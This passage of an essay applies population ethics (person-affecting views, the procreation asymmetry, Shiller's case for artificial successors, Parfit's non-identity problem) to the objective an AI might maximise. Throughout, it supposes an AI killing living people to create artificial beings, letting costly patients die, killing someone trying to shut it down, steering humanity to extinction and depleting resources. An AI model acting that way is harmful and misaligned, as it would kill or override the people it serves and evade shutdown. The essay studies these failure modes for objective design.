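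Asymmetry makes the ten slightly less safe. Suppose the AI expected their descendants to have bad lives, with a total wellbeing of −500. Letting everyone live and have children would score −100, while killing the ten without replacing them would score 0. Preventing the births without killing anyone would score higher still, so the danger arises only if killing is the easiest way to prevent them.

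### Replacing future people and killing living ones

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) surveys familiar theories and finds that only strong person-affecting views reject Beneficent Replacement, but that these views have serious drawbacks.

On a weak view, the effect on particular people is one important consideration among others. Replacing a human may not be an improvement for particular people, but it can be an improvement overall because it raises total wellbeing. A simple objective based on a weak view counts the wellbeing of the ten in full and multiplies everyone else's by a weight w between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is the same as for an AI that is unsure whether artificial beings have wellbeing, so the AI kills the ten once w is above 0.45. With Hong's ratio, it would kill them at a weight just above one in a thousand. A weak view therefore protects living people only if its discount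 on new beings' wellbeing outweighs their greater efficiency.

On a strong person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and worse only if it is worse for someone. Hong also assumes that people with good lives are not better off, worse off or equally well off compared with never having existed. On these assumptions, creating artificial beings in place of a future human is not an improvement, because it is better for nobody.

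Hong argues that the two populations cannot be equally good either. A is the human population, and B is the population after the replacement, which includes an artificial being called Super Siri. B+ is the same as B, except that Super Siri is a hundred times better off. B+ must be better than B, since Super Siri gains and nobody loses. If A and B were equally good, B+ would also be better than A. But nobody is better off in B+ than in A, because Super Siri does not exist in A. So A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

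A strong person-affecting view does little to protect future humans. If an AI is choosing whether to create human children or artificial beings, the view gives it no reason to choose the children, because neither group exists yet.

Killing a living person is different, because that person exists in both outcomes and is worse off in one of them. Nobody is better off, since the replacements would not otherwise have existed. If we add that an outcome is worse when it is worse for someone and better for nobody, then killing the person is worse than leaving them alone. The Super Siri argument does not undermine this, because it shows only that two outcomes cannot be equally good. Hong's conclusion about replacement therefore doesn't show that person-affecting views imply nothing about killing.

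Person-affecting views can fail to rank killing below sparing if they treat too many outcomes as incomparable. At one point Hong says that a strong view must treat any two different populations as incomparable, although in a footnote he allows that adding someone while making everyone else better off could be an improvement. If the stricter statement were right, killing a person would still be worse than sparing them. But killing a person and creating a new being would produce a different population, so that outcome would be incomparable with sparing the person. An AI could therefore avoid the objection to any killing by also creating somebody.

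Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* defends a view that has this problem. Bader objects that impersonal utilitarians want happiness to exist because it makes the world better, when they should want people to be happy because it is good for those people. But Bader, like Narveson, denies that a happy life is better for someone than never existing. Bader therefore ranks outcomes with the same number of people by total wellbeing, even if they contain different people, and does not rank outcomes with different numbers at all. As Hong notes, even adding one person while making everyone else better off would not be an improvement on this view.

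Counting the ten, there are 20 individuals in Renewal, 110 in Killing and replacement, 100 in Succession without killing and ten in Last generation. These numbers all differ, so an AI using Bader's view could not rank any of the outcomes. If it followed the natural rule of choosing any option that no other option beats, it could choose Killing and replacement.

The result is worse when the numbers of individuals match. Suppose the AI could kill the ten and create ten artificial beings at 130 each. This outcome would contain 20 individuals, like Renewal, but its total would be 1,300 rather than 1,200, so it would be better on Bader's view. To protect living people, a developer has to refer to those particular people, as a fixed list does, because matching the number of people is not enough.

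### Killing one person to benefit the others

Suppose the ten have 40 each, as in Renewal, and the AI can kill one of them and use the resources to give the other nine 5 more each. The nine gain 45 in total and the victim loses 40, so the total for the people on the list rises from 400 to 405. An AI with a fixed-list objective would kill that person.

A hard view forbids the AI from harming the ten in order to create someone new, but that does not help here, because nobody new exists and all ten are on the list. Thornley notes that person-affecting views typically add up the wellbeing of the people who are not extra. Among those people, such a view works like the total view.

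The trade becomes easier to justify as the list gets longer. With nine other people, each has to gain about 4.4 units to outweigh the loss of 40. With eight billion, each has to gain only five billionths of a unit, which could be a very slight improvement in the taste of their coffee.

The AI would usually have no reason to take an ordinary person's resources, because extra resources do less for people who already have plenty. People who need expensive care or do not have long to live would be most at risk. If a patient has 4 units of wellbeing left, and the resources for their treatment could give nine other people half a unit each, the AI would let the patient die. It might also kill someone who was trying to shut it down, if it expected the shutdown to reduce everyone else's wellbeing by more than the wellbeing that person had left.

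Philosophers call the objection to such trades the separateness of persons. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* also uses the dentist example. It is sensible to accept some pain at the dentist now to avoid more pain later, and utilitarians extend this reasoning from the moments of one life to the lives of different people. But the dentist's patient benefits from the treatment. When the AI kills one person, the victim loses 40 units and gets nothing in return, while other people gain 45.

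A developer could deal with this by adding a floor, a minimum level of wellbeing that any plan must leave everyone on the list with. With a floor of 35, the AI could neither kill one person to benefit the other nine nor choose Killing and replacement. It could still choose any of the other three outcomes, because the lowest figure in them is 40.

The floor is hard to set. A floor of 50 would rule out every outcome except Last generation, and no outcome would satisfy a floor of 60. In a large population, even a low floor would be impossible to satisfy if anyone had a fatal illness that the AI could not cure. The AI would then need another rule to choose between its options.

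The AI could avoid this if each person's floor were the wellbeing they would have had if the AI had done nothing, because it could always meet every floor by doing nothing. But in the example, the ten people depend on resources that the AI controls. If it did nothing, they might starve, so their floors would be close to 0.

Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that maximizes only the wellbeing of the worst-off individual, which would not need a fixed threshold. It would not kill one person to benefit nine others, because the victim would then be the worst off, with a wellbeing of 0. But it might spend almost everything on a tiny improvement for one very sick patient. And if the calculation excluded the dead, killing the worst-off person would be an easy way to raise the minimum.

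*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that protects the worst off less rigidly. It uses people's power to achieve their goals instead of their wellbeing, but the same mathematics could apply to wellbeing. Power is in bits, so someone who can reliably choose between two goals has 1 bit and someone with no choice has 0. Each person with power I adds a penalty of 2^(−ξ × I), where the designer chooses ξ, and the AI tries to keep the total penalty low.

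If ξ is 4, a person with 1 bit adds a penalty of 1/16 and a person with 0 bits adds a penalty of 1. Ten people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 0.625. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person's penalty alone is 1, which is more than the original total, so no gain for the other nine can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each, which is 15 people when ξ is 4. Protecting each person against gains for eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

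Death presumably leaves a person with 0 bits, so the same formula would protect people's lives if the AI kept the dead in the sum. Unlike a floor, it still gives the AI a way to choose when somebody has to lose. Heitzig and Potham say that this much aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But the AI would still take away one person's last choice if that prevented two others from losing theirs, whereas a right against being killed would forbid it to kill one person even to save two.

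## Would an AI that counts only living people let humanity end with them?

In Parfit's thousand-year case, everyone chooses a treatment that greatly extends their lives but leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether these people would have acted wrongly. A fixed-list objective gives an AI no reason to answer yes to either question. In the ten-person example, the AI would choose Last generation, the outcome closest to Parfit's case.

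Parfit describes two groups who would also answer no. Pessimists think most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to inflict life on a child. Parfit finds this fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but expects our successors to be able to prevent most suffering. Some optimists think most lives are worth living but accept two principles that lead to the same answer. The Narrow Telic Principle is that one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody, and the Narrow Deontic Principle is that an act cannot be wrong unless it is worse for somebody.

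In the thousand-year case, the people who take the treatment get what they chose. The children they would otherwise have had never exist, so humanity's end isn't worse for anyone. The same reasoning applies to the ten. Last generation gives each of them 55 units instead of the 40 they get in Renewal, and it isn't worse for the children who would have had 80 each, because they never exist.

Parfit believes both principles are deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, since it is natural to doubt that something can be bad if it is bad for no one. He objects to the loss of what later generations could achieve, and also argues that the principles give wrong answers when a choice changes which future people exist.

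The principles are more permissive than a fixed-list objective. They imply that Last generation is not worse than Renewal, but they do not require anyone to choose it. An AI that maximises the wellbeing of the ten has to choose Last generation, because it scores highest.

### From indifference to pressure

Narveson's slogan describes people as neutral about making happy people. A fixed-list AI is neutral in this way only when new people don't make the existing ones worse off. Suppose the ten could raise ten children and still have 55 units each. Renewal and Last generation would then both score 550, and the AI might pick whichever it considered first.

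In the example, human children reduce the ten's wellbeing, and by more than artificial beings do. On the fixed list, Last generation therefore scores 550, Succession without killing 450, and Renewal only 400.

The size of the loss doesn't affect the ranking. If the children took a hundredth of a unit from one of the ten and nothing from the others, the AI would still prefer that they were never born. People who share Narveson's neutrality can still have children for other reasons, such as love or family tradition, but an AI with a single objective has no other reasons to act on. It counts the living people's wish for descendants only insofar as that wish affects their wellbeing, and the figures already include this effect.

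The AI would probably not forbid births, because compulsory sterilisation would make people miserable and lower the score. It could more easily work on longer lives and better entertainment, and neglect fertility medicine, schools and family housing. If it discovered Parfit's treatment, it would have no reason to look for a version that left people fertile, unless infertility made them unhappy enough to justify the research.

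Weak person-affecting views, which count new people a little, do not solve the problem. The table shows the totals when the AI multiplies new people's wellbeing by a weight w.

| Outcome | w = 0 (fixed list) | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 400 | 480 | 800 |
| Killing and replacement | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Succession without killing | 450 | 1,350 | 4,950 |
| Last generation | 550 | 550 | 550 |

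Last generation ranks first when w is below about 0.011. Between 0.011 and 0.45 the AI chooses Succession without killing, and above 0.45 it kills the ten. Renewal does not rank first at any weight. If the AI gave weight only to new humans, Renewal would overtake Last generation once w passed 0.19, but at a high enough weight engineered embryos could again replace the living.

The stricter person-affecting views that Thornley describes are even less favorable to having children. If Last generation is available, hard and very hard views forbid Renewal because it leaves each of the ten people 15 units worse off. The feature that makes these views attractive as a safeguard against killing therefore also rules out creating the next generation. Soft views can permit Renewal but never require it.

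### How the procreation asymmetry adds to the pressure

The procreation asymmetry, which Jeff McMahan named in 1981, gives bad new lives much more weight than good ones. It can therefore lead an AI to oppose births even when they wouldn't make living people worse off.

Narveson defends the asymmetry by arguing that a miserable child has a justified complaint against whoever created them, while a child who would have been happy but is never created has no complaint. Timothy Sprigge replied that if the miserable child has a reason to complain, a happy child has a reason to be grateful. An asymmetric objective counts only the reason to complain.

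Suppose again that the ten could raise ten children and keep 55 units of wellbeing each. Each child has a 99% chance of a life at 80 units and a 1% chance of a life at −50. The AI ignores the good lives and counts the bad ones in full, so it expects the children to contribute 10 × 0.01 × (−50), or −5. Renewal therefore scores 545 and Last generation scores 550. The AI prevents the births, even though each child's expected wellbeing is 78.7 units.

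The result depends on the order of the program's calculation. If it first works out each child's expected wellbeing, it gets 78.7, a good prospect, which it then ignores, so Renewal and Last generation tie at 550. Both programs ignore good new lives and count bad ones, but only one ranks Renewal below Last generation. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) reviews the many difficulties in fitting the asymmetry into a theory that treats uncertainty plausibly. A developer would have to settle this before the AI made any decision about births, because every birth carries some risk of a bad life. Even the more lenient program would go back to preventing births if children made anyone on the list even slightly worse off.

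A large population is almost certain to include some bad lives. Nils Holtug imagines the last inhabitants of the Earth deciding whether to repopulate it. They will be equally happy either way. Repopulating it would create billions of happy people, but surely also a few miserable ones. If the misery counts against repopulating and the happiness doesn't count in favor, the last inhabitants should let humanity end. Very hard views have the same implication, since on these views it is wrong to create any number of good lives if even one bad life comes with them.

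Holtug finds this counterintuitive and proposes a weaker asymmetry, on which a bad life counts for more than an equally good one but enough good lives can outweigh it. In the example with the 1% risk, the good lives have an expected total of 792 and the bad ones −5, so an AI would object to the births only if it gave bad lives more than 158 times the weight of good ones. But giving full weight to good new lives is also what led the AI to kill the ten and create artificial beings, so the weaker asymmetry protects children only if something else protects living people.

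In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that knows no entity can suffer from its own non-existence, and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. It also knows that humans cannot accept this because evolution has biased them towards existing. It then "decides to act benevolently". An AI with an asymmetric objective could arrive at a similar policy without being nearly so pessimistic about life. It would only have to expect that some of the people born would have bad lives, as some have in every generation so far.

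### Shiller's argument for artificial successors

Succession without killing scores above Renewal on a fixed list even though the artificial beings count for nothing. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues for a similar outcome out of concern for future generations. The argument has five steps:

1. It is wrong to improve our own wellbeing at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who belongs to those generations. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.
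2. If so, we should also greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low. This is the Future Beneficence Principle.
3. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, without our ageing, cruelty or unfulfillable desires.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would support more wellbeing in artificial beings than in humans.
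5. Once such beings are possible, we should therefore let humanity die out and give them the resources.

Shiller's argument depends largely on the move from nonmaleficence to beneficence, that is, from a duty not to harm future people to a duty to benefit them. Many people accept that it would be wrong to enrich themselves by ruining the climate for later generations, but do not think they must make great efforts to give those generations a better life than their own. Shiller argues that this distinction is hard to maintain when our choices determine who will exist. We can rarely raise or lower the wellbeing of a particular person in the far future, and can only bring about one group at one level of wellbeing or a different group at another. A duty not to lower future wellbeing then amounts to a duty not to choose the worse-off group, which is hard to separate from a duty to choose the better-off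 one. Shiller adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects will harm some future people, so if benefits could not outweigh harms, hardly any such policy would be permissible.

Shiller compares the conclusion to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life out of the children they could have. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to imply that parents should choose the artificial child.

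Humans could be replaced without anyone dying early. Shiller says the argument does not involve suicide or justify imposing replacement on people. Each generation of humans could be much smaller than the one before, or a single generation could have artificial children instead of biological ones. The last humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. Shiller also accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have natural children, and describes replacement as "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, without claiming that it is obligatory. A maximiser would pursue replacement if it had the higher score, whether or not it was obligatory.

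A ban on harming living people would not stop this, because each of the ten living people is 5 units better off under Succession without killing than under Renewal. If a developer measured harm against Last generation instead, Succession without killing would harm each of them by 10 units, but Renewal would harm each by 15. Any limit strict enough to rule out artificial successors would therefore also rule out human children.

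Shiller considers whether humans might contribute something that artificial beings could not. Human imperfection may make life richer, but a designer could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them. Medicine might remove our defects, but human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. Humans also make the world more diverse, but artificial beings could be more varied, and a few small human communities would be enough to preserve our contribution. The last reply leads to the reserve described earlier, in which human births continue but nearly everything else belongs to artificial beings.

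Shiller says a sceptic could resist the argument in three ways: by denying that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, by finding something in humans that nothing else could replace, or by holding that we owe future generations very little. Shiller calls the last view extreme and says it has few adherents. A fixed-list objective is more extreme still, because it gives future generations no weight at all. The argument therefore doesn't apply to it, but the objective doesn't protect future children either. The AI would prefer artificial successors to human ones whenever they burdened the people on the list less, and would prefer no successors to either.

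### Would a last generation be a loss?

If nothing is lost when humanity ends comfortably, a fixed-list AI makes no mistake in choosing Last generation. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Going extinct can involve pain, fear and early death. Being extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no more people. Almost everyone thinks a violent process would be bad, but they disagree about the condition that follows it:

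- On equivalence views, such as Narveson's, only the process matters, so nothing bad has happened if people live long lives and freely choose not to have children.
- On further-loss views, the absence of later people is bad as well, perhaps far worse than any suffering on the way there.
- On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if there were no more people, though most who hold such views oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

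Killing and replacement is bad on all three kinds of view, at least if a painless death harms the person who dies. The views differ on Last generation. Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, imagines an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that the species disappears over 120 years. If the AI's arguments were good and nobody was coerced, an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection, while a further-loss theorist would call the outcome a catastrophe.

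Whether Succession without killing counts as human extinction depends on how "humanity" is defined. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life originating on Earth, and Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. Someone who fears the loss of future generations and accepts one of these definitions might not consider the outcome extinction.

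The most common argument for a further loss is that a great many good lives would never happen. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, trace it to Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, who called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit's argument for humanity continuing also draws on what future people could achieve. But if the loss consists only of missing wellbeing, happy artificial beings could make up for it, and in the example they would do so many times over.

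Other accounts tie the loss more closely to humans. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly, but others will outlive them. One explanation of why this matters is that humanity is an existing thing of value that we should conserve. Frick (2017) develops this idea in *On the survival of humanity*. He contrasts the view that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the view that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that we respond appropriately to that value by sustaining humanity. Frick has also defended the procreation asymmetry. Someone can therefore deny that we should create happy people for their own sake and still regret humanity's end.

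Frick's idea suggests adding a bonus to the AI's fixed-list total whenever humanity continues. A bonus above 150 would rank Renewal first among the four outcomes. But because the bonus rewards survival rather than numbers, the AI would look for the smallest population that earned it and use everything else to benefit the ten. It would also need a definition of survival. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes that Frick raises the question of what counts as survival without giving a positive answer. A developer would have to decide, for instance, whether humanity survives if everyone alive dies and machines raise a new generation that has never met an older human.

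*Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. This could give an AI a reason to keep humanity going, but that reason might weaken once the business was done, or if artificial beings could finish it in our place.

Lenman and Finneron-Burns take the other side. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter whether humanity ends sooner or later. Humanity will not last forever, so an AI can affect only when it ends, and on Lenman's view the timing matters only to particular people. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds Lenman's argument convincing. Toby Handfield similarly argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There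 may be impartial reasons too, but Handfield expects these eventually to favour ending the species sooner.

Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She assesses these reasons using contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only the last two count, because they happen to people who can object on their own behalf. People who never exist cannot reject a principle. Last generation would therefore be wrong only if it harmed or distressed the ten, and by stipulation they are better off in it than in any other outcome.

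Beard and Kaczmarek reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick that possible people might have a claim to exist. If they do, the ten possible children have a claim against Last generation. But this reply would support an AI's artificial successors at least as strongly. Succession without killing includes 90 possible artificial beings, each with a better life at stake, and the idea of a claim to exist isn't limited to humans.

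Owen Clifton raises a different problem for anyone who measures the loss from extinction in terms of wellbeing. In an abstract published by Queen's University, he observes that losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia. This counts against the total view's explanation of why extinction is bad, but not against the judgement that losing a good future is bad. It is hard to believe that nothing would be lost if ten happy people had no children when they could have had ten even happier ones. Lenman and Finneron-Burns give reasons to distrust that judgement, but a developer who built a fixed-list objective would be risking humanity's whole future on the assumption that they are right.

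### How much the living would have to give up

The total view favors keeping humanity going, but it can require enormous sacrifices from people already alive. Thornley compares two possible futures. In the Good Future, the Earth supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, for a total of 10^17 wonderful lives. In the Short Future, a disaster ends humanity a century from now, soon after the present generation has died.

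The eight billion people alive today are on course for wonderful lives too. Suppose they could make the Good Future slightly more likely, and the Short Future correspondingly less likely, by making their own lives barely worth living. Thornley calculates that an agent maximising expected total wellbeing must demand this sacrifice if it shifts the probability by roughly 0.0000008, or eight in ten million. Dividing eight billion lives by 10^17 gives a lower threshold of eight in a hundred million. Either way, the agent would demand the sacrifice from everyone alive even though it would almost certainly make no difference.

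Person-affecting views do not require this sacrifice of the living. Hard and very hard views forbid it even if it would guarantee the Good Future, and soft views at most permit it. This advantage is probably the best reason to want an AI to give priority to people who already exist.

A fixed-list AI, however, would also refuse much smaller sacrifices, such as having every living person give up one pleasant afternoon to secure the Good Future. It would work hard to prevent a nuclear war or an epidemic that threatened anyone on its list. But if it learned of an asteroid due to strike after everyone on the list had died, it would try to deflect it only to relieve the worries of people still alive.

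## How does the non-identity problem change what the AI does to later generations?

A fixed-list AI ignores everyone born after it starts. A developer could try to correct this with a rule that the AI must never make anyone, including people not yet born, worse off than they would otherwise have been. This rule does not oblige the AI to create as many happy beings as possible. But it forbids much less than it seems to, because almost any large choice also changes which people are born later, which is known as the non-identity problem. The rule therefore may not stop the AI from poisoning rivers or using up minerals that later generations will need.

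### Clare's child and the energy policy

Parfit explains the problem by comparing two women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child has a disease that will kill it at 40. If she takes a painless treatment, the child will live to 80. Refusing would clearly be wrong, because it would be much worse for the child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40, after a life well worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to 80.

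Most people think Clare should wait. But the later child would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. If Clare conceives now, the child who dies at 40 is no worse off than if Clare had waited, because that child would then never have existed. This is easy to miss because "her child" can mean either one particular person or whichever child Clare ends up having.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Parfit's energy-policy case, where a community chooses a cheap policy that increases global warming. Several centuries later, floods, droughts and hurricanes kill many people and greatly lower the quality of life of many others. But the policy also affected whom people married and when they had children, so different people would have been born under the more expensive policy. As long as the victims' lives are worth living, the cheap policy is not worse for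 any of them, even those it kills.

A delay of a few minutes can change who is born. Parfit mentions that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The essay *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes a drive to the grocery store that slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom conceive a child that day at 8:41 instead of 8:38. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on the problem, even making a stranger pause in the street can change who is born.

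An AI that managed an economy would set working hours, train timetables and interest rates for millions of people. Its decisions, including many unrelated to births, would change who met whom and when they conceived almost everywhere. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the AI had chosen differently.

### Depletion that makes nobody worse off

Suppose the AI in the ten-person example can carry out Renewal in two ways. If it conserves resources, the ten living people have 40 units each and their ten children have 80 each. If it depletes resources, the ten living people have 42 each and ten different children have 20 each.

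A rule against making anyone worse off permits depletion, because the living people gain and the children at wellbeing level 20 would not exist without it. The rule may even forbid conservation. If depletion would otherwise happen, conserving leaves each of the ten living people 2 units worse off and benefits nobody who would exist anyway. On a harm-minimisation view, conserving does 20 units of harm and depleting does none. The AI could continue to deplete the world until later lives were barely worth living. It would have to stop there only if the rule also treated creating a bad life as a harm.

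A fixed-list AI would also choose depletion, because depletion scores 420 rather than 400. If the same ten children were going to exist either way, it would still choose depletion, but the rule would forbid lowering their wellbeing from 80 to 20.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer considers a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now, but gives much better lives to the trillions who live two centuries from now and later. The policy also changes who those trillions are. An AI with only the rule against making people worse off would have no reason to choose it.

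The philosopher David Heyd points out that a choice may also affect people whose existence does not depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports an example in which someone buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. This may not make their own child worse off, but it could injure a neighbour's child who would have existed anyway. The risk to such people would be enough to condemn many careless acts by individuals, but it would give an AI that ran the whole economy much less reason for restraint, because the AI's choices would also change which children the neighbours had.

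### Accepting that depletion is not wrong

The philosopher David Boonin accepts the conclusion. He agrees that depletion can make the world much worse, but denies that an act can be wrong if it is worse for nobody. In one of his cases, Wilma avoids the inconvenience of taking some pills by conceiving a child with a genetic disease instead of a different, healthy child. In another, a wealthy society chooses a risky energy policy to raise its standard of living slightly, and toxic waste is likely to leak 500 years later and kill tens of thousands of people. Boonin thinks neither choice is wrong. He calls the verdict on the energy policy "the Even More Implausible Conclusion", but thinks the other solutions are no more plausible.

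To make it easier to accept that these choices are not wrong, Boonin compares them with a rich person's failure to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life. Giving would be better, but most people do not think that failing to give is wrong. He also suggests that our intuitions mislead us because people with low wellbeing have usually been made worse off by somebody, and we forget that nobody has been made worse off here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who keep this difference clearly in mind still think depletion is wrong.

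Parfit objects that the comparison with charity brings in the question of how much people must sacrifice. Suppose Wilma could have the healthy child without any sacrifice by herself or anyone else, and without violating any rights. Having the less healthy child instead would still be worse for nobody, so Boonin would have to permit it, even though there would be no reason in its favor. Risberg argues in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's reasoning also permits creating a person whose life is not worth living instead of a different person with a good life, which is harder to accept.

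Boonin is not the only philosopher who accepts that we may create a person with a barely good life instead of someone else with a wonderful one. Thornley lists eight in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Even if they are right about what people may do, their view is a poor guide for an AI, because an AI that did as much for living people as the view permits would deplete the world every time.

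### Rights, and other ways to wrong someone

Another answer is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. James Woodward gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still violated Smith's rights. Similarly, David Velleman holds that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, even if they could not have been born into better ones. A developer could turn this into a minimum standard for everyone whose existence depends on the AI.

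Parfit tests this answer with a third woman, Sarah. Any child she has will die at 40, after a life well worth living. She and her husband very much want a child, and there is none they could adopt. Most people think Sarah may have the child, which suggests that she does not violate its rights. But Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly, it must be because she could have had a different child who would have lived to 80, and that does not violate the rights of the child she has.

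The encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty. In a case from Gregory Kavka, a couple agree to conceive a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000. A right not to be born a slave seems to explain why this is outrageous. But an enslaved couple who could not escape would violate the same right by having a child, and it is hard to believe they would be acting wrongly.

A minimum standard would still be useful to an AI developer, because a minimum of 30 units would rule out the depletion in the example. But above that level the AI would have no reason to give children 80 units rather than 31, and it could always meet the standard by making sure that nobody was born.

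Some philosophers define harm without comparing how someone fares with how they would otherwise have fared. Elizabeth Harman argues that causing someone to be in pain, ill or disabled harms them, even if they could not have existed otherwise. This explains what is bad about depletion. But every life contains some pain and illness, so an AI that tried to minimise such harm would prevent all births.

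Melinda Roberts instead argues that, before the AI chooses, any particular future person has a tiny chance of existing whether it conserves or depletes. If the chances are about equal and the person would have a better life under conservation, conservation gives them higher expected wellbeing, so depletion is worse for them. This argument works best when nobody can predict who will be born. It does not help with Clare, whose first child could not have existed without the disease, and it would be less useful for an AI that chose among embryos and knew which person each choice would produce.

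### How much should it matter who is born?

Parfit's own answer is the No Difference View, which holds that a bad effect matters just as much morally when it is worse for nobody. Depletion lowers the next generation's total wellbeing by 600 units, and on this view an AI should treat that as seriously as if the same ten children would exist either way and each lost 60 units. It would then conserve, since the ten living people gain only 20 units from depletion.

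Parfit first based this view on an impersonal principle. If the same number of people will exist in two outcomes, the one in which their quality of life is lower is worse. Critics find impersonal reasons mysterious, because the outcome is worse for nobody. Wilkinson (2024), in *The Two-Tier Problem*, points out another uncomfortable implication. People usually think the authorities may overrule parents who refuse treatment that would prevent a serious disability in their child. If selecting a different, healthier embryo matters just as much, an AI would have an equally strong reason to interfere in who is born.

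Many philosophers therefore prefer a two-tier view, on which it matters if later people are worse off than others who could have existed instead, but matters more if a particular person is worse off than they could have been. Wilkinson illustrates the difference with a medicine that causes birth defects. One programme would detect pregnancies early and change the mother's medicine, which would benefit the child she was already carrying. Another would require women taking the medicine to use contraception, so they would have different children later. If the contraception programme prevented twice as many birth defects, the choice would depend on whether benefits to particular people counted more than twice as much.

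Nobody has been able to say how much more they count. Jeff McMahan, who is sympathetic to a two-tier view, observes that the difference seems slight in some cases and vast in others. On why this is so, he writes, "I cannot answer these questions." But an AI that maximised a score would need an exact weight. In the depletion example, it would conserve only if it gave the children's wellbeing more than a thirtieth of the weight it gave the wellbeing of the living.

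An AI could also exploit the discount. Wilkinson imagines a drug company learning that its medicine sometimes causes malformations. Instead of fixing the problem, it adds a harmless ingredient that changes the timing of ovulation. Any children with malformations are now different people from those who would otherwise have been born, so on a two-tier view the harm counts for less. An AI that planned to pollute a region could do the same by slightly altering everyone's routine beforehand.

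Parfit's main objection is that a two-tier view can rank outcomes in a circle. The table shows how long three people live in each of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| C | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

B is better than A, because Tom lives 20 years longer in B, and this counts for more than the 20-year difference between Dick's life and Harry's. Likewise, C is better than B because Harry lives 20 years longer in C, and A is better than C because Dick lives 20 years longer in A. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, although each contains one life of 80 years and one of 60.

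An AI that gives every outcome a single score cannot rank them in a circle. Its developer could avoid the circle by deciding in advance whose wellbeing gets full weight, such as the ten people alive now. But this is the weak view from the previous section, and Renewal did not rank first at any of the weights considered there.

Wilkinson defends a different version, in which the extra weight comes from special duties. Suppose a doctor can either give a 60-year-old patient, Jack, one more year of life, or use the money to ensure that a future child will be someone who lives to 80 rather than someone else who lives to 60. Many people think the doctor should help Jack, even though the other outcome is better. If Jack had not yet been conceived either, the reason to favour him would seem much weaker. Wilkinson concludes that public-health policymakers, who have no special duties to people not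 yet conceived, should usually choose whatever does the most good, no matter who is born as a result. An AI managing an economy seems more like a policymaker than Jack's doctor. If a developer gave it a doctor's loyalty to everyone now alive, it would risk what Parfit describes: each generation might favour its own members over later people who stood to gain more, and together they might "wreck the Earth".

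### Pairing people who would exist in each other's place

Wide person-affecting views try to explain why Clare should wait in terms of particular people. In later work, Parfit argued that existing can benefit a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. The child Clare could have now would benefit from a life of 40 years, but much less than the child she could have later would benefit from a life of 80. Parfit's Wide Principle is that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less, whoever they are.

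When the number of people can differ, Parfit considers both an outcome's total benefit to people and its benefit to each person. Succession without killing is better than Renewal in both respects. Killing and replacement contains more total wellbeing than Succession without killing, but less per individual if the AI counts the dead. The AI's choice between them would therefore depend on how it weighs total against individual benefit, which Parfit only began to work out. This version treats nobody as extra, and it gives living people little more protection than an impersonal objective does.

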